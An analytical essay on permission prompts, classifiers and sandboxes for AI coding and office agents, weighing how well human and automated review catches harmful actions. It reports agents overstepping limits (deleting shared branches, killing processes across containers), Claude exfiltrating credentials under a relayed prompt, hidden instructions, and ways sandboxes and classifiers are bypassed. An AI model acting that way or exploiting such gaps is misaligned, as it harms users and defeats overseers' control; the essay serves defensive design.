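Anthropic reported in spring 2026 that users approved about 93% of permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%. These rates do not prove that users were inattentive, since most requests are harmless and a careful person would approve them.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 5 are harmful. A perfect reviewer approves the other 995 (99.5%), and someone who always clicks "yes" approves 100%. These approval rates are nearly the same, and the rate depends far more on how many requests are harmful than on how carefully anyone reads them. Real users refuse 7% of requests, more than this perfect reviewer does, presumably because they also turn down harmless requests they find unnecessary or misguided. Their refusals might therefore include all the harmful requests or none.

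Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. So people do read some of what the agent shows them. The two rates are only roughly comparable, because someone who rejects a plan may simply prefer another approach.

A better measure is how often people refuse requests known to be harmful, along with how often they refuse harmless ones. Anthropic measured the first with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through a coding session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

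Anthropic published this result to justify replacing the prompts. The testers were also working on other people's code, so they had less to lose than a developer with a production database. But even if developers caught such commands three times as often on their own projects, they would still miss more than half of them.

People catch more threats when they expect them. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. The average player caught two thirds of the threats, but about 34% of the commands were threats and players knew to look for them. Some players caught every threat by refusing nearly everything. Overall, 35.2% caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking at most a fifth of the safe commands, so catch rate alone isn't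 enough to judge reviewers.

Most teams can run a small version of Anthropic's test by occasionally showing people a dangerous-looking command that the software will not run, and recording their answers. Even a small sample is informative if the result is bad. If none of 20 people refuses the command, the true catch rate is probably below 14%.

### Why people approve harmful requests

Security researchers described the problem long before coding agents existed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) summarises some of the older work. Felt and colleagues found in 2012 that few people read or understood the permission screens shown when they installed an app. Böhme and Köpsell found in 2010 that people habitually accept consent dialogs that resemble familiar ones. Akhawe and Felt found in 2013 that the effectiveness of browser warnings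 depends heavily on their design, so habituation is not a fixed property of users.

Developers describe much the same experience with agents. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Deadlines made this worse. One interviewee with three hours left to deliver something said, "I'm not going to read anything".

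These are self-reports, and respondents probably overstate how closely they supervise agents. In the much smaller sample of *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 users said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to stop the prompts. In the logs, such a click looks like trust, so Salerno and colleagues warn against tools that learn from past approvals what a user wants to permit.

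Fatigue doesn't fully explain why people approve actions they didn't request. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, gave 113 people without software backgrounds a simulated day of 18 agent actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to review every action still approved 40% of those outside the task, though 18 requests is hardly an exhausting number. The unrequested actions often looked useful. For example, 30 of 34 people let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight. Participants reported feeling in control under all three designs Yan compared, including the one that blocked the least, so user satisfaction is a poor guide to how much oversight exists.

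Part of the trouble is that approval prompts often show a command without showing what it will do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in commercial products are a single-line raw command. A command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it also approves whatever the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt showed the command but not its effect on the files. Some reports fell into both groups.

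Hossain and colleagues tested how much people's judgments of agent requests improve with better approval prompts. In their example, a user wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a report, then asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the problem. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, with one of four kinds of prompt.

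| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

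Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The further gain from stating the consequence might be due to chance, since the adjusted estimate ranges from about 20 points better to 4 points worse. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, though they had only 12 decisions to make and no project of their own to finish.

### From 100 prompts to 16

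A sandbox can reduce the number of questions, because the agent no longer has to ask about actions that stay inside it. In its internal use, Anthropic found that an operating-system sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. A developer who used to see 100 prompts a day would then see

100 × (1 − 0.84) = 16.

Showing people fewer prompts leaves them time to read a full log with each one. At the speeds that Hossain and colleagues measured, 100 short prompts would take about 27 minutes a day, while 16 prompts with a full log would take about 10.

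The 84% figure measures the drop in prompts, not how carefully people review the remaining ones. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated several approval policies under assumed levels of fatigue and concluded that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are those that matter. A team can roughly estimate whether they are by comparing approval rates in its own logs before and after adding the sandbox. At a 93% approval rate, users refuse 7 of every 100 prompts. If the sandbox removes only requests that users would have approved, all 7 refusals remain among the 16 prompts left, and the approval rate drops to 56%. If it removes prompts at random, about one refusal remains and the rate stays at 93%.

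Two findings suggest that people who get fewer prompts won't automatically pay more attention to each one. One group in Yan's experiment set standing rules in advance and saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18. When prompted about an action outside the task, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that saw every action. The comparison is imperfect because people who had forbidden a category of actions never saw prompts for it. Several practitioners interviewed by Salerno and colleagues also said that they pay less attention when the agent works in a controlled environment. This is reasonable for actions that stay inside the sandbox, but the remaining prompts are mostly requests to reach outside it.

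### When the user is the way in

Even an attentive expert may not help if the harmful instruction comes from that expert. In Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, an employee gave Claude Code a researcher's harmful prompt, and Claude sent stored credentials off the machine in 24 of 25 runs.

The 24 in 25 figure measures how reliably Claude followed that prompt. It doesn't show how many employees would have fallen for the request, since the exercise involved only one employee. An approval prompt would have helped no more than the model-level defences, because the person answering it had already decided to help a colleague.

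Developers run other people's commands all the time, so being competent does little to protect them. Anthropic concludes that only hard limits on what the agent can reach would have worked. A team should therefore treat its own users as a possible source of hostile instructions, even if none of them is malicious.

After the exercise, staff shared the prompt in Anthropic's internal chat, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read those messages. The team added a marker to the discussion so it could tell whether an agent had picked up the text. Other teams that run such exercises should probably store their test prompts where no agent can read them.

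### Automated review as a substitute

If people rarely catch harmful requests, a second model might do better. Claude Code's auto mode sends proposed actions to a classifier instead of the user. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, auto mode is now the built-in default for terminal sessions, so in many deployments a person no longer reviews individual actions. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default.

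Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes the procedure:

1. Tools that only read, and edits to files inside the project, run without review. So do actions that the user's own narrow rules permit.
2. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. The agent therefore cannot argue for an action, and text hidden in a web page does not reach the classifier.
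3. A quick first check gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower check reasons through the case and makes the final decision.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The full procedure stopped about 83% of overeager actions, in which the agent goes further than the user wanted while trying to help. For example, an agent asked to "clean up old branches" might delete branches on a shared server. The procedure also blocked about 0.4% of harmless actions. The quick check alone would have missed 6.6% of overeager actions instead of 17%, but it would have blocked 8.5% of harmless ones, so Anthropic accepted more misses to get far fewer false alarms.

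The 0.4% rate comes from 10,000 actions in the sessions of Anthropic's own employees, whose projects may differ from other people's. The 83% rate comes from only 52 real overeager actions, about 9 of which got past the classifier. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. At a 17% miss rate, an agent that attempted one such action a week would get about nine past the classifier in a year.

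In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history. Auto mode is therefore less reliable when instructions are vague. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test with deliberately ambiguous tasks, found that auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped, partly because many were file edits that never reached the classifier.

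The published rates are also weak evidence of how the classifier handles a harmful request from a user who has been talked into making it. Anthropic has since added a category of actions, including sending secrets to outsiders, that the classifier should refuse even if the user asks. This change addresses the February exercise more directly, although a user can still leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

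Later tests were more favourable. Auto mode blocked 89% of the planted commands that the 1,053 testers saw. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that auto mode had allowed. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, so the 89% does not replace the earlier 83%. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, wrote attacks to defeat the classifier, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made improvements. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, but people may choose manual approval for riskier work.

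Auto mode is probably a good replacement for approving permission prompts out of habit, but it doesn't adequately replace a sandbox. Anthropic describes it as one layer of defence inside a sandbox, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### A checklist for real oversight

A team should answer these four questions for each kind of action an agent can take, considering its actual users on a busy day. If any answer is no, the design should not count on a person to prevent harm from that action.

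1. **Can the user read the action?** Show real prompts to a few typical users and ask what would happen if they clicked "yes". Developers may understand a shell command, but an office worker usually won't, which later influenced how Anthropic isolated its product for office work. Even developers can lose track when one agent delegates work to several others.
2. **Is there time?** Multiply the number of prompts per day by the time it takes to read one properly, and include every session that a user runs in parallel. Then check how quickly the action takes effect. Inside Anthropic, auto mode stopped an attempt to kill processes across roughly two thousand containers, and a person watching the output could hardly have interrupted that in time.
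3. **Is there a reason to look?** People who have seen hundreds of harmless requests expect the next one to be harmless too. Planted requests show whether they still look, and may give them a reason to. It also helps if a named person is responsible for the outcome, particularly for agents that run overnight.
4. **Can it be undone?** Just over half of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues check the agent's work after it has finished. This is adequate for an edit that version control can reverse, provided that the agent cannot also delete the backups. It is too late for a leaked password or a sent email.

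## Choosing isolation to fit the oversight available

People miss many harmful requests, so a sandbox has to stop some of them without relying on human review. Anthropic concludes that the less able a product's users are to judge what the agent is about to do, the stronger the isolation should be. Unnecessary restrictions slow experts down, but non-experts can be harmed when a product leaves them to make decisions they aren't equipped to make.

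Suppose an agent tidying a folder asks to run a command that deletes every file ending in ".tmp". A developer may notice that the command would also delete matching files in all the subfolders. Most office workers would not understand the command, so asking them to approve it would not add any oversight.

### Anthropic's three designs

claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, runs code in a gVisor container on the company's servers. Each session gets its own files, which disappear when it ends. Nobody reviews the commands, and the code has no access to the user's computer. It can do little damage there, but it also can't work on the user's own projects.

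Claude Code runs on a developer's machine because it needs the developer's files, tools and shell. Anthropic assumed the typical user can read shell commands and already installs packages from strangers several times a week. With the sandbox on, commands can change files only in the project folder and contact only approved domains. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, sandboxed commands can still read most of the computer, including the files where cloud tools keep their keys, unless someone blocks the folders containing them.

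If the sandbox makes a command fail, Claude can ask to run it again outside the sandbox. A program on the host can therefore run commands without the sandbox's protection, and a hidden instruction or a tired user clicking to approve could lead it to do so. An organisation can disable these reruns, but each developer can still add programs to the list of those that always run outside the sandbox.

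The first version of Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, ran entirely inside a virtual machine. The agent could see only a settings folder and a folder the user chose to share from the computer. No program had the authority to run a command outside the virtual machine. The user only had to choose the folder in advance, which takes far less expertise than judging shell commands one at a time.

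| Product | Who supervises | What the agent's code can reach | Who can grant an exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | Nobody reviews individual commands | A temporary container on Anthropic's servers | Nobody during a session; an organisation's administrators set network access |
| Claude Code, sandbox on | The user, or a classifier in auto mode | The project folder for changes, most of the computer for reading, approved domains | The user or the classifier, unless an administrator has disabled reruns |
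| Cowork, first version | The user watches the task, not its commands | The shared folder and permitted network destinations, from inside a virtual machine | Nobody for a single command; the user chooses folders, and administrators can limit the choice |

The rule explains the difference between Claude Code and Cowork well, but it fits claude.ai less neatly. Although many of its users can read code, Anthropic isolated the code claude.ai runs mainly to protect its own servers and to protect customers from one another, and no customer can supervise a stranger's session. The strength of isolation should depend on whether the people who could be harmed, who aren't always the users, have any oversight.

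An approval prompt can be useful to a non-expert if it describes a consequence rather than a command. An office worker can judge "delete these 12 files?", for example. Cowork asks before it permanently deletes files, and Anthropic advises users to manually approve actions where a mistake would be hard to undo, such as making a purchase or sending a message. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* tells users not to expect to check every command, and to watch instead for warning signs such as a website they never mentioned.

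### Why Cowork's agent loop left the virtual machine

In the first version of Cowork, the agent loop ran inside the virtual machine along with the commands it started. If the virtual machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working, so Claude couldn't help the user find the fault. Anthropic therefore moved the loop onto the host and left code execution in the virtual machine. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, the file and web tools now keep working during such a failure, while shell commands return a message that the workspace is unavailable.

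Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine. They were hard to audit there, updates to the virtual machine could break them, and some needed to connect to other programs on the host, such as a database.

This change weakened the boundary around part of the agent. The tools that read and change files or fetch web pages now run on the host, where a permission system inside the application limits them. Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal because the hypervisor still confines shell commands and any code that Claude writes.

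That reasoning is fairly convincing for the file tools. A tool that reads one file does one predictable thing, so a permission check can cover it, whereas a shell command may start other programs that have not been checked. The reasoning is less convincing for local MCP servers, which have the same rights as any other program the user installs, though administrators can disable them on managed computers.

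An outside analysis of the local version suggests how much protection a tool loses when it moves out of the virtual machine. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Cowork* found a service with full administrator rights and no firewall rules inside the machine, and concluded that the boundary around it provided nearly all the protection. Anthropic's own account is similar. Two of the six isolation mechanisms operate outside the guest's kernel and would still work if an agent took full control of the guest, and Anthropic deliberately kept the other four minimal.

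Stronger isolation can also reduce oversight. Many companies run security software that monitors programs on every laptop, but it can't monitor those inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can collect event logs afterwards, but this isn't live monitoring. Under the rule, a team chooses isolation to fit the oversight it already has, but that choice can change how much oversight is left.

Most new Cowork tasks now run on Anthropic's servers instead of the user's computer. Anthropic began offering these sessions in July 2026, and they are now the default. The loop and the code again share a temporary sandbox, and a proxy controls the sandbox's network traffic. The sandbox can't reconfigure this proxy. When the agent needs a local file, it sends a request through the desktop app, which checks the user's permissions and opens only folders the user has connected. This puts the loop back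 behind a strong boundary, but Anthropic's servers process any local files the agent opens.

No version of this boundary covers what the agent does through the user's accounts. An agent in a perfectly isolated sandbox can still send an embarrassing email if it has access to the mailbox. With computer use, Claude clicks and types in the user's own applications with no sandbox between it and the screen, and Cowork's protection against deleting files doesn't apply. An office worker who turns on computer use therefore gives up much of the protection the virtual machine was meant to provide.

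### What OpenAI and Cursor chose

OpenAI's Codex and the code editor Cursor both serve developers, so the rule predicts designs similar to Claude Code's. Both companies built roughly that for agents running on the user's own machine. The table draws on OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Cursor's *Run Modes* and Anthropic's documentation.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local sandbox | Off until the user turns it on | On by default | On for shell commands in the recommended mode |
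| Where commands can write | Project folder | Project and temporary folders | Project and temporary folders |
| Network at the start | Blocked until approved | Blocked | Open to a built-in list of package and developer sites |
| Who reviews a step outside the sandbox | The user, or a classifier in auto mode | The user, or optionally a second model | A classifier, then the user if the agent persists |
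| In the cloud | A virtual machine | A container, offline by default once set-up is complete | A dedicated machine, where the agent never asks |

Codex bases its starting mode on whether the project folder is under version control, which keeps earlier copies of every file, rather than on the user's skill. If it is, Codex recommends letting the agent edit the folder. Otherwise it recommends read-only access. This is a sensible thing to check because version control lets even a beginner recover from a bad edit, which an expert may not be able to do without it.

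A Codex user can turn off all approval prompts and keep the sandbox, so the agent does what it can within the sandbox's limits. Cursor's "Run Everything" mode removes the prompts, the classifier and the sandbox. On a local machine, that combines the least supervision with the least isolation, which is the opposite of what the rule recommends.

Cursor's recommended mode is much more cautious. It immediately runs actions the user has allowed in advance, puts other shell commands in the sandbox where possible, and sends the rest to the classifier. This classifier can open files on the user's machine, for example to read a script the agent is trying to run, whereas Claude Code's classifier receives no tool output. Reading files should help with commands that look harmless but start a harmful script, though it presumably also exposes the classifier to any instructions hidden in those files.

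OpenAI's optional reviewer checks only actions that already need approval. It blocks those it rates as critical risks, and allows high-risk ones only if the user has clearly authorised them. If the reviewer crashes or takes too long, the action doesn't run.

None of the three companies uses a virtual machine by default for local coding. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026) explains why Cursor chose Seatbelt on Macs. Containers would have limited users to Linux programs. Apple's App Sandbox would have required Cursor to sign every program an agent might run, including ones the agent had just written. Virtual machines started too slowly and used too much memory.

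NVIDIA's security researchers disagree with the objection to virtual machines, pointing out that the extra delay is often small compared with the wait for the model. Both positions are reasonable for different work. A developer building a Mac application needs Mac tools, which a Linux guest can't run. A server that runs agents on Linux projects doesn't have this problem, and snapshots can remove most of the start-up delay.

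### NVIDIA's required and recommended controls

NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks agents to find their weaknesses, published a list of controls in January 2026. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* makes three of them mandatory, whoever the user is:

1. Block network connections except to known destinations.
2. Block changes to files outside the project folder.
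3. Block the agent from changing configuration files anywhere, including inside the project. Such files can contain commands that other programs later run outside the sandbox.

NVIDIA recommends a separate kernel but does not require one. It considers gVisor better than sharing the host's kernel but possibly weaker than full virtualisation. It also recommends blocking reads outside the project, sandboxing the whole development program and not just its shell, supplying only the credentials a task needs, and rebuilding the sandbox regularly so that old secrets don't accumulate.

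NVIDIA's remaining recommendation is that a person approve an action that would break the sandbox's rules every time it comes up, and that software never save the answer. Suppose a developer has a good reason to let an agent change a file that runs whenever a terminal opens. If the software saves that approval, a hidden instruction could later make the agent change the file again without anyone being asked.

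OpenAI is less strict with its own staff, who can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session. Anthropic lets an organisation turn off permanent approvals in Cowork's cloud sessions. Which policy is better depends on how often people need exceptions. Requiring fresh approval for each one is worthwhile at three a day, but at 100 a day, people will stop reading the requests, and the stricter policy may well provide less oversight than the looser one.

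NVIDIA's answer is to sort actions into four tiers so that few of them reach a person:

1. Company-wide bans on access to critical files outside the project, which no approval can override.
2. Free reading and writing inside the project, except for configuration files.
3. Specific exceptions that the work regularly needs, such as reading one particular key.
4. Refusal of everything else, unless a person approves the individual case.

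A recurring exception therefore belongs in the third tier, where someone writes it down as a narrow rule. This is safer than clicking "always allow" in the middle of a task, because the person writing the rule has time to think about its scope. Similarly, the code editor Zed lets its agent request most exceptions, but not write access to a project's version-control folder.

NVIDIA's later *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* ranks security measures for agents that assist office workers, based on six months of tests. The first is to let only specific, authenticated people give the agent instructions. NVIDIA's testers had found agents that held one employee's credentials but obeyed anyone on the internal network. The next measures are sandboxing commands, limiting network access and keeping secrets out of the agent's reach. NVIDIA also advises leaving out the command line wherever possible.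 For office work, that may be better than isolating it, since an agent that only moves files doesn't need one.

### Levels of autonomy and levels of risk

Several companies number the levels of agent autonomy, but the numbers aren't interchangeable. Witts (2025), in *NVIDIA Demonstrates AI Agent Exploits*, reports that NVIDIA's researchers call fully autonomous systems Level 3. Docker uses "Level 4" for coding agents when discussing unattended work. A policy that permits "Level 3 agents" therefore needs to define what those agents may do without asking.

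Claude Code's permission modes are more useful for this purpose because each has a definite meaning. The most restrictive mode lets the agent only read without asking. The next also lets it edit files, the third lets it do most things subject to a classifier, and the least restrictive lets it do nearly everything unchecked. Anthropic pairs these modes with isolation, requiring no sandbox if the user reviews every action, and a container, a virtual machine or a sandbox around the whole agent if nobody does. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* adds that the built-in sandbox is not enough for fully unattended runs because it covers only shell commands.

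NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* grades deployments by risk and not by autonomy:

- **Isolated:** coding with disposable data, a restricted network and no credentials for production systems, which are those that real customers use.
- **Connected:** work with approved services, using short-lived credentials, masked data and limits on spending.
- **Production:** changes to live systems, with access for one task at a time, independent checks and human approval for high-impact actions.
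- **Adversarial:** tests of powerful models or of models without their usual safeguards, with communication blocked by default and the strongest isolation.

NVIDIA assigns these profiles by how much authority the agent has, how much damage it could do and how likely it is to behave like an attacker, not by how skilled the user is.

### Objections to the rule

#### Reach and capability may matter more than skill

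For a single harmful request, a rough estimate of the expected loss is

chance that the reviewer misses it × damage within reach.

The following amounts are illustrative. Suppose an agent can read a key to a live customer database, and misuse of the key would cost $200,000. Without the key, the worst outcome is a morning spent restoring files, at $1,000. A reviewer who catches 14% of harmful requests, about as many as Anthropic's paid testers did, leaves an expected loss of

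0.86 × $200,000 = $172,000.

A much better reviewer who catches half of them leaves $100,000. Removing the key and keeping the weaker reviewer leaves 0.86 × $1,000 = $860.

The objection is therefore right that a team should reduce what the agent can reach before relying on anyone's judgment. Skill still matters for the access that remains, because some jobs need the live database and somebody has to judge the requests that use it.

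A model's capability can also increase or reduce the risk. NVIDIA's testers find more capable models harder to manipulate. But these models are also better at getting around restrictions, and they write more ambitious commands, which are harder for a person to check. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview because it considered the possible damage too great. NVIDIA also cites incidents from the summer of 2026 in which agents from several developers went beyond their intended limits while running for long periods with reduced safeguards.

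A more capable model may therefore justify fewer prompts, but it needs a boundary that is harder to break. Anthropic acknowledges that capability is an important part of the total risk, though it mentions only the user in its rule.

#### Experts make mistakes too

Expertise offers little protection against a harmful prompt from a trusted colleague, as in Anthropic's February 2026 exercise.

The choice of product is also weak evidence of who is using it. Claude Code is a product for developers, but Product Talk's *How to Use Claude Code Safely* is written for people without a technical background. It advises them never to let Claude do anything on their machine that they don't understand, which would probably rule out much of what a coding agent does.

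These cases are a reason to base isolation on how well people actually catch harmful requests rather than on their job titles. They also support setting a few limits that no one, including an expert, can override during a session. Blocking access to stored keys is a small inconvenience for most developers, and it works just as well when they trust the wrong person.

Claude Code no longer relies mainly on its users' expertise, because Anthropic made auto mode the default for interactive sessions. Under Anthropic's rule, losing an expert reviewer would call for stronger isolation unless auto mode's classifier is at least as good. The classifier did better than people in Anthropic's tests but still misses some overeager actions, so it seems unwise to treat the sandbox as optional, as Anthropic does, on a laptop that holds valuable credentials.

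#### Friction drives people to switch protection off

Users complain that sandboxes stop their work. In *The configuration settings for sandboxing and auto-run are lacking*, a post on Cursor's forum, a developer describes an agent that couldn't run a single test in the sandbox. The agent also slowly re-downloaded hundreds of code packages because it couldn't access the copies already on the machine. The developer found constant approvals too slow and running everything unprotected far too dangerous. In *Allow list disappears unless you choose sandbox*, another user wants to bypass the sandbox because so many things fail in it.

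Two complaints show how the problem arises, but not how common it is. Haugland reports that a third of requests on supported systems ran in Cursor's sandbox in February 2026. The sandbox had been released shortly before, so the figure doesn't show how many people had tried it and given up.

A well-configured sandbox can reduce friction. Cursor's sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. Early versions of the agents often repeated a blocked command without identifying why it had failed. Cursor changed the error messages to name the restriction and sometimes suggest requesting more access, and the agents then recovered much better. Its settings now also allow shared access to downloaded packages, which addresses the first developer's complaint.

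The remedy for friction is therefore usually a sandbox that fits the work better. A virtual machine that contains the right tools may interrupt a user less than a light sandbox that blocks the test suite. A team should run a normal week's work in a sandbox and fix the most frequent failures before making it compulsory, because a compulsory sandbox that breaks the build will push some developers to a different agent with no sandbox.

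### A decision table

The table combines the rule with these objections. Its recommendations are judgments, not measured thresholds. The right row depends on the most sensitive thing the agent can reach, and the right column depends on the worst supervision it will have, for example while the developer is at lunch.

| What the agent can reach | A person who can judge exceptions, in time | A classifier, or a user who can't judge commands | Nobody |
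|---|---|---|---|
| Replaceable files, no secrets, little or no network | Operating-system sandbox | Sandbox around the whole agent, with fixed limits | Container with gVisor, or a virtual machine |
| Private files or internal services | Operating-system sandbox, keys unreadable, fresh approval for each exception | Virtual machine; only administrators can widen the limits | Virtual machine, short-lived credentials, all exceptions refused |
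| Live systems, payments or messages to outsiders | Virtual machine, access for one task, approval of each high-impact action | The agent prepares the change, and a qualified person carries it out | No direct access; the agent leaves a proposal |
| Any of these, with a model that can find new software flaws or lacks its usual safeguards | At least a virtual machine | A virtual machine on a separate computer | A separate computer with no connection to live systems, and automatic shutdown |

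The last row sets a minimum and doesn't replace the limits above it. For example, a powerful model that works with private files still needs short-lived credentials. Unreviewed code, such as a project downloaded from a stranger, is also a good reason to use a virtual machine in any row, because it can attack a shared kernel even if the model is harmless.

Some tasks should move to a different row. If an agent needs the customer database only to learn its structure, a copy with invented customers is enough, and the task moves from the third row to the first. Making the copy usually takes less work than building the isolation and supervision that the real database would require.

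### Three deployments

All figures in these examples are illustrative.

#### A developer watching a coding agent

A developer uses an agent to add a feature to an online shop and stays at the desk while it works. The project is under version control, but the laptop also holds a key to the live customer database. An operating-system sandbox is enough if it blocks access to the key, limits changes to the project folder and allows network connections only to the destinations the project needs. The agent can test the feature on a small database of invented orders.

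Suppose the agent asks for 10 exceptions a day, 4 of them to read the same documentation site. After adding that site to the allowlist, the developer only has to decide on the other 6 requests individually. At 40 seconds each, this takes 4 minutes a day.

If the developer later runs five such agents in parallel, the 6 requests become 30 and take 20 minutes, with constant switching between tasks. The developer is as skilled as before, but the oversight is worse, so it would be better to treat the agents as if a non-expert were supervising them and move them into virtual machines with fixed limits.

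#### An office worker sorting files

An office worker wants an agent to rename 3,000 scanned invoices and sort them by supplier. The worker can't judge shell commands but can easily tell whether an invoice is in the right folder. The agent should therefore run in a virtual machine or a cloud session, with access only to a copy of the invoice folder. It doesn't need general internet access, a mailbox or control of the screen. If company policy forbids processing the invoices on another firm's servers, the worker can't use a cloud session or any agent that sends the documents to an outside model.

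The worker supervises the result by checking that there are still 3,000 files and that 50 random invoices are under the right suppliers. If 5 of the 50 are wrong, roughly 300 of the 3,000 probably are too, and the worker can discard the copy and start again with clearer instructions.

Virtual machines don't prevent this kind of mistake. Keeping the original folder makes the mistake harmless, so the agent must not be able to change that folder. An even simpler design would replace the shell with a tool that can only read, rename and move files within the copy.

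#### An unattended overnight run

Suppose a team wants an agent to update outdated packages in 40 projects overnight. The design should assume that nobody will answer the agent's questions, because someone woken at 3 a.m. to approve a command is a poor reviewer. Claude Code's non-interactive runs work this way by default, denying any action that would need approval unless the team has set up another way to approve it. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web* describes an agent that sends its questions to the user's phone, which suits daytime tasks.

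Each project gets its own virtual machine, which the team deletes after saving the proposed changes, so a harmful package in one project can't read the other 39. Each machine has a credential that expires by morning and can only be used to submit changes to a separate branch of its own project, so nothing reaches customers before a developer has reviewed it. The agent can't change its own settings or the tests that run automatically on every submission. Time and spending limits stop a run that gets stuck.

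Suppose 3 of the 40 updates fail because they need a website that isn't on the allowlist. The team can check the site in the morning and repeat those 3 the next night. Allowing access to the whole internet would have avoided a one-day delay on 3 routine updates, but it would also have let the other 37 runs contact anyone.

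## Deciding what to reuse and what to build

Once a team has decided how strong the isolation should be, it has to decide whether to reuse or write each part, such as the hypervisor, proxy or permission checker. The usual advice is to reuse existing software. That is good advice for kernels and hypervisors, but it assumes that older software is safer, that someone has really tested it and that the team will keep it up to date.

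### The argument for reuse

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) explains why people rarely notice errors in protection software. If a photo editor saves pictures upside down, someone complains the same day. But ordinary users don't try to open files they have no right to, so a broken permission check can go unnoticed for years. Saltzer and Schroeder therefore wanted protection mechanisms to be small and simple enough to inspect line by line.

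Few teams could inspect a modern isolation program that way. Firecracker has about 85,000 lines of code and runc about 310,000 (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026, *AI Code Sandboxes*). At an assumed 200 lines an hour, one reviewer would need 425 hours for Firecracker and 1,550 hours for runc, which is most of a working year.

A team that reuses an isolation program benefits from other people's attempts to break it. Andronchik and Lokhmakov studied five products that run code written by AI agents, each built on a different isolation program, and counted the security flaws published for those programs between May 2024 and May 2026.

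| Isolation program | Type | Published flaws | Flaws that might let code break out |
|---|---|---|---|
| runc | Container | 4 | 4 |
| gVisor | Substitute kernel | 3 | 0 |
| Firecracker | MicroVM | 2 | 2 |
| Cloud Hypervisor | MicroVM | 2 | 1 |
| libkrun | MicroVM | 0 | 0 |

The Linux kernel had about 3,500 published flaws in the same two years, compared with 11 for all five programs together. The ratio exaggerates the difference, because the kernel is far larger and many of its flaws have nothing to do with isolation. But it still supports the preference for a small boundary over a shared kernel.

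The developers of runc, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor released each fix on the day they announced the flaw. This is partly because researchers usually report a flaw privately and wait for the fix before anyone publishes it. Outsiders also helped with the one Cloud Hypervisor flaw that might let code break out, which a member of the Qubes OS security team reported and an engineer at Meta fixed.

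libkrun's zero is the least reassuring number in the table. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no academic study of libkrun and no fuzzing by its developers, meaning automatic testing with huge numbers of malformed inputs. They think the likeliest explanation is that nobody has searched it properly. The same is true of most components that teams write for themselves, so a clean record is weak evidence for those too.

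### Anthropic's experience

Anthropic concludes that "the weakest layer is the one you built yourself". It reports that the hypervisors, seccomp and gVisor in its products held, while the software it had built around them had flaws. A custom proxy let data out through an approved destination, and start-up code acted on a project's settings before the user had agreed to trust the project.

This is one company's account of its own products, and it doesn't include how often each part was attacked. If most attackers went for the proxy because it looked easier, the hypervisor's clean record is weaker evidence than it seems. It is also unclear whether the proxy failed because it was custom. It compared the destination with the allowlist, as designed, and the destination was on the list. A mature proxy with the same list would have let the same data out. The error was in the rule, and a team can't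 avoid that kind of error by reusing existing software. Anthropic's remedy was another custom proxy with a better rule.

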